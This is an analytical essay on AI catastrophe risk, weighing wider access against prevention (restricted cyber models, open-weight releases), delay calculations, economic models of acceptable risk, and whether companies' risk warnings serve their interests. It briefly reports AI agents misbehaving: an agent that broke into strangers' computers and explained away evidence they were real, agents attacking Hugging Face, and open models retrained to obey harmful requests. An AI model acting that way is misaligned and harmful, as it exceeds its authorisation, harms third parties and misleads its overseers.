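Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, so whether an unequal future qualifies depends on what its owners do with it. Much of that potential could survive a very unjust division of the benefits if the owners allow new ideas, new settlements and better lives for later generations, but most of it could be lost if they freeze society as it is. That loss is possible even if people are comfortable, because Ord's dystopias include worlds that a small group imposes on everyone else and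 worlds that people have mistakenly come to want.

The loss must also be permanent, and even a stable arrangement may be reversible. Suppose that after a century the majority votes to take half of the owners' wealth. If the owners have to comply, the inequality was extreme but reversible. If they can ignore the vote, and every later attempt to change things would also fail, the world meets Ord's definition, provided that the futures it has closed off were much better than the one people have.

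## When wider access and catastrophe prevention conflict

Spreading AI widely is one defence against concentrated power, but it also gives more people access to the technology's dangerous abilities. A developer has to choose between access and prevention when an ability has both good and harmful uses and the developer can't separate them. Software security is the clearest case, because a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the engineer who wants to repair it and the criminal who wants to break in, and both may type the same request.

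Many measures don't force a choice between wider access and catastrophe prevention. The table sorts measures by their effect on these two concerns, with a real example of each type. Two examples involve Mythos, Anthropic's line of models for cybersecurity and biology, and one involves Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Effect | Example | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
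| Helps both | Anthropic's pledge of $4 million to groups that secure open-source software | Anyone can use the repaired programs free, and attackers have fewer flaws to exploit |
| Helps one at no cost to the other | A 68% fall in the price of Mythos models during 2026 | Approved users pay less, but the rules on who qualifies stay the same |
| Gives up access for prevention | Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview | Fewer attackers can use the model, and fewer defenders |
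| Gives up prevention for access | Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights | Anyone can run the model, and its safeguards did not stop testers from developing attacks with it |

Anthropic made the pledge when it launched Mythos Preview. It charged approved users $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. By November it charged $8 and $40 for a newer version, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

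Better safeguards can reduce how much a company must give up of one goal to pursue the other. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos's cyber abilities. By mid-June it had released Fable 5, a public model that blocks or limits help in the riskiest areas. The November versions of Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and on a test of scientific work Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Most scientists therefore lose little by using the public version, though a security researcher may lose a lot.

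Amodei's September call for slower progress would cost more, because it would delay useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

### A break-even calculation

A delay costs the lives that AI would have saved in the meantime. It breaks even when it prevents as many expected deaths as it causes:

required cut in the chance of catastrophe = lives the delay forgoes ÷ lives the catastrophe would take

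The first row of the table assumes, as in the earlier case, that AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths. A one-year delay would then mean 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. To offset them, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.075 percentage points. Each later row changes one of the first row's assumptions and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Required cut, in percentage points |
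| --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.075 |
| AI would have saved everyone who dies in a year (62 million) | 0.78 |
| AI would have saved 600,000 people | 0.0075 |
| The catastrophe would kill 800 million people | 0.75 |
| 130 billion future people count as much as living ones | 0.0043 |
| The same future people count a tenth as much | 0.029 |
| There is a 50% chance that the delay reduces no risk | 0.15 if it does reduce risk |
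| There is a 90% chance that the delay reduces no risk | 0.75 if it does reduce risk |

The deaths caused by a year's delay may come long after that year. If AI-designed medicines take 20 years to reach most patients, starting a year later still loses a year of their full benefit, but the resulting deaths happen two decades later.

Counting lives also treats every death as an equal loss. If each person saved by AI gained ten years of life and each victim of the catastrophe lost 40, counting years instead would lower the threshold in the starting case to about 0.019 points.

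The figure for future people assumes 130 million births a year for 1,000 years. Giving these people full weight lowers the threshold by a factor of about 17, so someone who cares a great deal about future generations should accept a delay even for a very small reduction in the risk of extinction. A catastrophe that left enough survivors to rebuild would not justify the same adjustment.

Doubt about whether a delay would work can matter as much as doubt about the risk. If a delay has a 90% chance of having no effect, it must remove at least 0.75 percentage points of risk when it does work to be worthwhile. That might be realistic for someone who puts the total risk at 10%, but it is impossible if the total risk is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median estimate.

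Delay could also increase the risk of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential risk and growth*, argue that faster technological development typically lowers the total chance of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk for a while. A society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. It also becomes richer, so it has more to protect and gives up less wellbeing when it spends money on safety. The second reason holds only if governments spend the money.

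The calculation suits a delay to AI as a whole. Withholding a single dangerous ability would usually lead to far fewer deaths than a general delay, but the disaster this might prevent can also be much smaller. If restricting a hacking model led to 100 deaths, and an attack using the model would kill 10,000 people, the restriction would have to cut the chance of that attack by one percentage point to save as many lives as it lost.

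### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against higher consumption. In his first model, the only decision is how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Jones tries chances of 1% and 2%, and admits that both figures are "completely made up".

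The next ingredient is a utility function, which converts a person's consumption, c, into wellbeing:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Death counts as zero wellbeing, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

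Jones then works out what a year of life is worth. Americans value one at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra spending. Society should keep running the AI until:

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly hazard

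With a 1% hazard, the right-hand side is 10. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before it reaches 10. That takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction, a risk worth accepting under the model's assumptions. If γ is 2, consumption needs to rise only 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

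With a 2% hazard, the right-hand side is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should never start the AI at any of these values of γ.

The acceptable risk falls steeply because wellbeing has a ceiling once γ is above 1. In Jones's version with γ at 2, an average American has 6 units of wellbeing today, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. People would therefore be risking all 6 units to gain at most 1. When γ is 1 there is no ceiling, so a large enough gain in consumption can justify almost any risk.

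Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single risk at the moment society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if consumption would grow at 2% a year without the AI. In the last two columns, AI also halves death rates, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
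| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A short calculation reproduces the 7.1%. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, a jump to infinite consumption would raise wellbeing from 6 units to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14.3%. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway. At Jones's discount rate, that growth is worth half as much as the jump, so the acceptable risk is halved.

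Longer lives raise the cutoffs so much because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. They can also reverse the effect of discounting the future less. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, discounting less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves death rates, because later generations would live longer too.

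Jones's model leaves out the possibility that safety research makes AI less dangerous while society waits. It also counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is much worse, because it also prevents all future generations, would want lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

### Bostrom's timing for people now alive

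Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the safety research that Jones omits, but counts only people who already exist. It starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching therefore increases expected lifespan whenever the risk of killing everyone is below 97%:

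(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. The 97% figure also does not mean that a risk that high would be acceptable, because waiting for a safer launch may be much better than either choice.

Waiting another year is worthwhile if safety work improves a person's odds of survival by more than the chance of dying during that year reduces them. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. If the yearly chance of dying is constant, it is 2.5% for someone with a life expectancy of 40 years. The first three years of research are worth waiting for, and they lower the risk of catastrophe to about 10%. A fourth year would remove only about two more percentage points, which is not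 quite enough to justify the wait.

The share of people who actually die each year is 0.78%, about a third of that 2.5%, because the world's population is young. With the actual share, the best wait in this example would be eight years, so small changes to a model like this can lengthen it by years.

In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay before launch is usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. An early launch is favoured if that progress is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the delay. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, but noted in a preface that they would affect the best timing overall.

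### Who receives the gains

Both models leave out whether the benefits of AI reach everyone. In Jones's model, everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and in Bostrom's, everyone gets the longer life. One version of Bostrom's model gives extra weight to people who are worse off, which shortens the best delay, but this weighting doesn't ensure that sick people get the treatment.

If only a tenth of people receive the 1,400-year lives and the rest keep their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 77%. But for the other nine-tenths, the break-even risk is zero, because they share the danger and gain nothing.

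Jones notes that poorer people would accept more risk for growth than richer people, since extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. The average American should refuse to run an AI that brings 10% growth at a 2% hazard, but this poorer person should want to run it for about five years. If most of the gains go to other people and the poorer person's consumption grows by only 2% a year, they should refuse too. How society divides the gains therefore affects how much risk its members have reason to take.

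### Who could use Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Nolan (2026) reports that the company was worried about large-scale attacks using AI in 2026.

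Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Ten of its eleven launch partners were large American companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and JPMorganChase. The eleventh was the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

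The restriction left out the general public, most software companies and most governments. European institutions got no access at first, according to CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself For Its Mythos Exclusion*. Improve the News reports that in the dispute that followed, critics objected that a few mostly American organisations were deciding who stayed safe, and defenders of the limits replied that each additional user increased the danger.

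Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) describes the problem for poorer countries as one of timing, in which some organisations can prepare early and others must deal with the consequences later. Verfassungsblog (2026) adds that those without the best models fall behind in business and science as well as security, and that Europe has no realistic prospect of building such models soon.

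In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included operators in power, water and healthcare, sectors largely missing from the first group. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it favours large countries and global suppliers. A country of 5 million people has no domestic system that 100 million people depend on, but losing its only electricity grid would be a disaster for everyone who lives there. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. If 200,000 need them, the first 200 recipients made up 0.1% of that group.

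People outside the programme still benefited from it. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A repair to a widely used operating system protects a clinic in Kenya as much as a bank in New York, if the clinic installs it. But the partners may not have checked software that only the clinic uses.

The main argument for the restriction was that it gained time, since Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. In November Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted users, but security teams and life scientists could apply. Access also depended on the American government, which had made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for part of June.

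### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous so that it could still give it to everyone. It had taken fewer precautions with Kimi K3, whose weights it released in summer 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. NIST also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

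Its successor, K3.1 Pro, became much better at hacking during training, although Moonshot had not intended this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

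It measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a working copy of the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3%, so the removals cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who can try many different flaws needs only one success. Much of the ability probably comes from general programming skill. If so, a developer could not remove all of it without making the model worse at ordinary work.

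Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The release was defensible by that standard. Moonshot said the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash also scored higher on Moonshot's own test, at 85.7%, so an attacker could already download a more capable open model.

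The weakness of this standard is that it sets no upper limit on danger. Whenever the best closed models improve, open models can become more dangerous and still comply. Open developers can also cite one another's releases, so each can truthfully claim to add little danger while together they add a great deal.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir, IBM and AMD called for open models to be freely available (Gibson, *Tech leaders clash over open source AI*, 2026). In September, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open software, backed calls for more American open models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). The title seems to answer Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published three days earlier.

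The advocates' main argument is that open models spread control over AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection. Any of the three could raise prices or cut off a customer, but nobody can take back a model a company has downloaded.

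Open models are also usually cheaper, and their users can retrain them for a local language or run them without sending private data abroad. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists under authoritarian governments need AI that those in power do not control. Moonshot says that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. This would help the kind of defender that Project Glasswing left out.

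The critics mainly argue that the same permanence also protects attackers. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can close a user's account. A downloaded model has no such filter, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. In September 2026, Anthropic argued on these grounds that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

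Advocates sometimes exaggerate how widely open weights spread control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as nearly 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. A farmer or an activist will have to use the model through a company that owns the hardware. Open weights give that person more companies to choose from, and let a university or a small government run its own copy. The memory requirement also stops an attacker from running the model at home, but the attacker can still rent computers.

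A ban would be difficult to enforce. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could carry one out and how it would affect countries that want control over their own technology. One country's ban would not remove copies abroad, and would probably deter honest companies more than criminals.

The UK institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that restricting access delays the spread of abilities by only months, at least for abilities that open developers are free to match. The delay helps defenders more if they can repair their software quickly. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had moved the bottleneck from discovering flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them, so more money and staff for repairs would make the same delay more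 useful.

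## Whether companies' risk warnings serve their own interests

In the dispute over open weights, most companies took the side that suits their business. Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model, wants models to be free to download. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, called a competitor's open model a major risk. Either company may still be right about the danger.

Critics make the stronger claim that companies warn of catastrophe because doing so benefits them. They often treat three different accusations as one. The first is *advertising*, that a warning makes the product sound powerful. The second is *regulatory capture*, the shaping of rules to serve the companies they should restrain. Here the accusation is that warnings lead to rules that burden rivals. The third is *postponement*, that talk of future disaster delays rules on what companies do now.

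| Accusation | What has to be true | What would support it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Customers or investors pay more for something they hear is dangerous, and the company warns them for that reason | Sales plans that use the danger; warnings that cluster around launches and share sales | Warnings older than the product, or warnings that put buyers off |
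| Regulatory capture | The company wants rules that cost its rivals more than itself, and uses fear to get them | Draft laws that favour it; support for such laws | Opposition to laws of this kind; support for laws that exempt small firms |
| Postponement | Rules on present conduct would cost the company money, and it talks about the future to delay them | Lobbying that cites future danger as a reason to leave present conduct alone | Present rules that pass anyway, or stall for other reasons |

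Risk warnings can help a company capture regulation only if they lead to rules, but they help it postpone regulation by holding rules back. A company could want both only if it wanted strict rules for future systems or for its competitors, and light rules for the products it sells today.

### Advertising

The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the charge that AI companies' risk warnings are advertising, which he summarises as the claim that AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do a customer's office work (Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes a different version of the charge, that fear helps sell security products. He told a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September 2026 that people were talking about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked, "And what better way to create demand than to create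 a problem?" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*).

AI companies had products to sell, and Anthropic charges approved users for Mythos. But in two months those users found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which Anthropic had not created.

Investors are another possible audience for the warnings. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, the Associated Press explained what the companies had to gain by reporting that both were preparing to sell shares and had political goals ahead of the November elections. Analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced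 models.

The critics' evidence is mostly the timing of the warnings, which has other explanations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown days after two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that the danger to humanity was getting too little attention. One researcher who resigned that month, Jacob Coxon, wrote that his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The Associated Press says the companies treated his post as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders, which may be true, but they didn't choose when he wrote it.

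The charge that companies' risk warnings are advertising fits warnings about misuse much better than warnings about loss of control. A bank that hears a model can find flaws in any operating system may want to buy it. It has less reason to buy an agent that broke into strangers' computers and explained away the evidence that the computers were real, as Anthropic reported Mythos 5 did.

A company's sacrifices are harder to explain as advertising than its words are. Anthropic's six-week training delay is one example. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company described the delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular incident. But the sacrifice may be small. Lifland estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous abilities by two or three days, and if it holds back useful ones by no more than that, a cynical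 company could accept the same delay.

Amodei answered the charge in June 2026, when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him about "doom marketing". According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), he said he discusses remedies, including taxes and new kinds of jobs, in every interview, but people who see three-second clips on social media miss them. He also said that "no doom is coming" but that people should see the problem in advance.

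Amodei's reply was mostly about unemployment. Huang had called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and accused executives of confusing jobs with tasks. Amodei pointed to the pages of *The Adolescence of Technology* that distinguish the two. This is a fair answer to the complaint that he offers only gloom, but it doesn't address the complaint about motive, since a person can propose remedies and still profit from fear of AI.

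### Rules that burden rivals

Rules can favour large companies even if they apply equally to everyone. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for an audit, the fee would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million.

Legislators can avoid burdening small developers by exempting them, so the details of a law matter more than the speeches about it. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have burdened few start-ups, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to capture regulation. Any such plan would be more likely to show in the draft AI bill that Anthropic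 circulated in Congress in 2026 than in its essays.

The charge of self-interest fits one of Amodei's proposals better. He wants strict limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic nothing. He defends the limits on safety grounds, because without them American companies could slow down only until Chinese companies caught up. But the limits would help Anthropic even if that argument were wrong. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell the chips.

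Huang told CBS in September that the companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" rather than asking for new regulation, Hong reports. This fits Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver well, but it is wrong as a description of everything the companies ask for, because in June Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Whether a waiver would serve safety or the firms would depend on its terms, such as whether it froze current leaders' market shares and whether a newcomer could join.

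Large companies could also use a reputation for safety to keep rivals out without any new law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thinks they can present themselves as the safest bet to investors and suppliers of computing power, leaving less money and fewer chips for smaller developers. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector," he says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), a shorter version of the Associated Press report. This is a prediction, and Rolfes gives no example of a small developer that lost funding this way. If he is right, fewer companies will control the most capable models, even if the large ones are sincere about safety.

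### Rules on present conduct

The fullest account of postponement is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), by the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. It starts with a meeting in New York in December 1953, where American tobacco executives decided to ask for more research on smoking rather than deny the existing findings outright. Other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies use a new tactic. They exaggerate a future danger so that present harms look small, and they claim that only the makers of AI can control it.

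In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That March, Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on training new language models, which none of them observed. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

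Parts of this are persuasive. Musk incorporated xAI in the same month that he signed the call for a moratorium, so he at least had no intention of leaving the field. But the Future of Life Institute organised the letter, and neither Altman nor Amodei signed it, so it is little evidence of OpenAI's or Anthropic's motives. Kayser-Bril also writes that official documents, such as those from the American government in 2016, never mentioned the collapse of society, but a White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the possibility of human extinction. The report advised, however, that such distant concerns should have little effect on current policy.

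The outcome in Europe fits the theory only loosely. The AI Act that became law in 2024 kept its rules on uses such as hiring and policing and included extra duties for the most powerful models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on high-risk uses, citing competitiveness and unfinished technical standards. Those reasons are closer to Pichai's fear of missing out than to a fear of extinction.

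Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry has always played down the danger of its reactors, and takes AI companies' unusual readiness to warn about their own products as a sign of cunning. It could equally be a sign that some of the people in charge are worried. If frightening the public about one's own product were a reliable way to avoid regulation, more industries would probably have tried it. However, Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it in secret.

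Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a similar criticism of the 2026 warnings. She told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance, hacking incidents or AI in war, where the systems "are already used to kill people". Her experience inside OpenAI gives her view some weight, but she was describing an effect of the warnings, which does not establish why the companies issued them. Amodei and Altman both cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down, so the companies have been less evasive about hacking than she suggests.

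Both the left and the industry now call warnings of AI catastrophe a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and military AI while executives grow very rich. Huang also calls fears of extinction a distraction, as Ruberry reports, but he wants no new AI laws. Experiments on public attention can test whether the warnings distract people, but not whether anyone intends them to.

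### Seventy-five company documents

One place to look for a company's strategy is its own writing. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept 25 relevant results per company, all collected by July 2025. The documents were 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. They left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed other businesses.

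They used *critical discourse analysis*, which involves reading texts closely to see how language gives some people authority and makes their position seem natural. Two of the researchers developed a list of codes, such as "Enforcement Limitations" and "Cautious Innovation", and refined it by separately coding samples from each company. One of them then coded all 75 documents, and the team looked for patterns and omissions.

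They found that the companies describe safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but rarely make clear who would be accountable for a particular harm. The companies cite experts, committees and former officials to establish their authority. They compare AI to aircraft and nuclear power, and present safety as work that is never finished, which also gives them an excuse when something goes wrong. They welcome regulation, but with conditions. Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended changing liability law only after thorough research had shown that existing law fails.

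Google's advice on liability resembles the tobacco companies' request for more research, and following it would postpone rules on present conduct. The advice does not mention extinction, so a company that wants to delay such rules evidently has simpler arguments than warning of extinction.

De and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus contains no internal documents and that their interpretations may not generalise. Public documents also can't establish motive. Anthropic, for example, explained its wish for surgical rules by saying that clumsy ones would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophe. A company that feared catastrophe might say that, but so might one that wanted to spend less on compliance. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need internal emails, lobbying records or the testimony of former staff. A comparison with companies that seldom mention extinction, such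 as Meta, would also help. If those companies ask for the same light rules in the same language, that language probably doesn't depend on talk of extinction.

### Who gives the warnings

In his most general charge, Huang told CBS that the warnings made no sense to him, so the people who give them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He then said, "I don't know what their motives are." His inference works only if nobody could sincerely believe the warnings. In June he had suggested that executives who make sweeping claims about jobs have a "God complex", which would mean they believe what they say.

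Many people who believe the warnings have no AI company to promote. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Several people have given up money or a position to speak about the risks. Hinton left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

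Alexander also shows that Amodei's concern predates his company. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race and hoped developers could cooperate.

Alexander concludes that all three accusations are "clearly false". He has a stake in the question, having co-written with Kokotajlo a well-known scenario in which AI takes over. His conclusion also goes further than his evidence, which shows that Amodei didn't invent his fear to sell Claude but doesn't rule out that he later found this long-held belief to be good for business.

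The journalist Garrison Lovely approached the question from the other side in December 2024, with *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* in the newsletter Obsolete. If fear of extinction served the industry, Lovely reasoned, the heads of its largest companies should spread it. Most did the opposite:

- Nadella said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI that matches people across the board.
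- Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question in 2023 and called for regulation.
- Huang told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

Lovely found only one serving head of a very large technology company, Musk, who had stated plainly that AI might end humanity. Pichai had said that humanity might lose control of the technology, but the interview presented this as a problem of fake images. In 2014, Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to dinner with Facebook researchers, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings so that lawmakers would not think companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

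These statements refute the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy, but they are weaker evidence about individual companies, whose interests differ. Amazon and Apple would gain little from a licensing system designed around OpenAI, so their lack of alarm doesn't show that OpenAI's warnings were disinterested. Google's position has also changed since 2024, and its leaders have now backed a slower pace.

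### Altman's changing tone

Sam Altman's statements are more useful than Amodei's for testing the accusations because they have changed so much. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI company to advertise then, since OpenAI began that December, but by May he was proposing one to Musk. In an email later made public in a lawsuit, he wrote that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI and probably helped to attract money and researchers. Warnings used this way resemble advertising, though both men seem to have believed them.

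In May 2023 Altman signed the statement on extinction and told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. OpenAI was then the clear leader, so this turn fits capture better than any other does. It also partly fits postponement. In June 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI was asking for light rules on existing products while its chief executive asked for strict ones on future models. However, the lobbying document dated from 2022, and in it OpenAI based its case on its safeguards rather than on the risk of extinction.

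Altman's tone then softened. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was change in the labour market. OpenAI was about to raise $6.6 billion, and the governor of California was days away from deciding on SB 1047, which the company opposed. If warnings of extinction were meant to attract investors or win regulation, this was an odd time to omit them. The simpler explanation is that he wanted to avoid the bill and reassure investors. Lovely also allows that experience with ChatGPT may have made him less afraid.

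By September 2026 Altman was alarmed again. He agreed with Amodei on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). In *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. He called the Hugging Face attack the company's biggest wake-up call. On 30 November he proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. He wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading laboratory should commit to the same.

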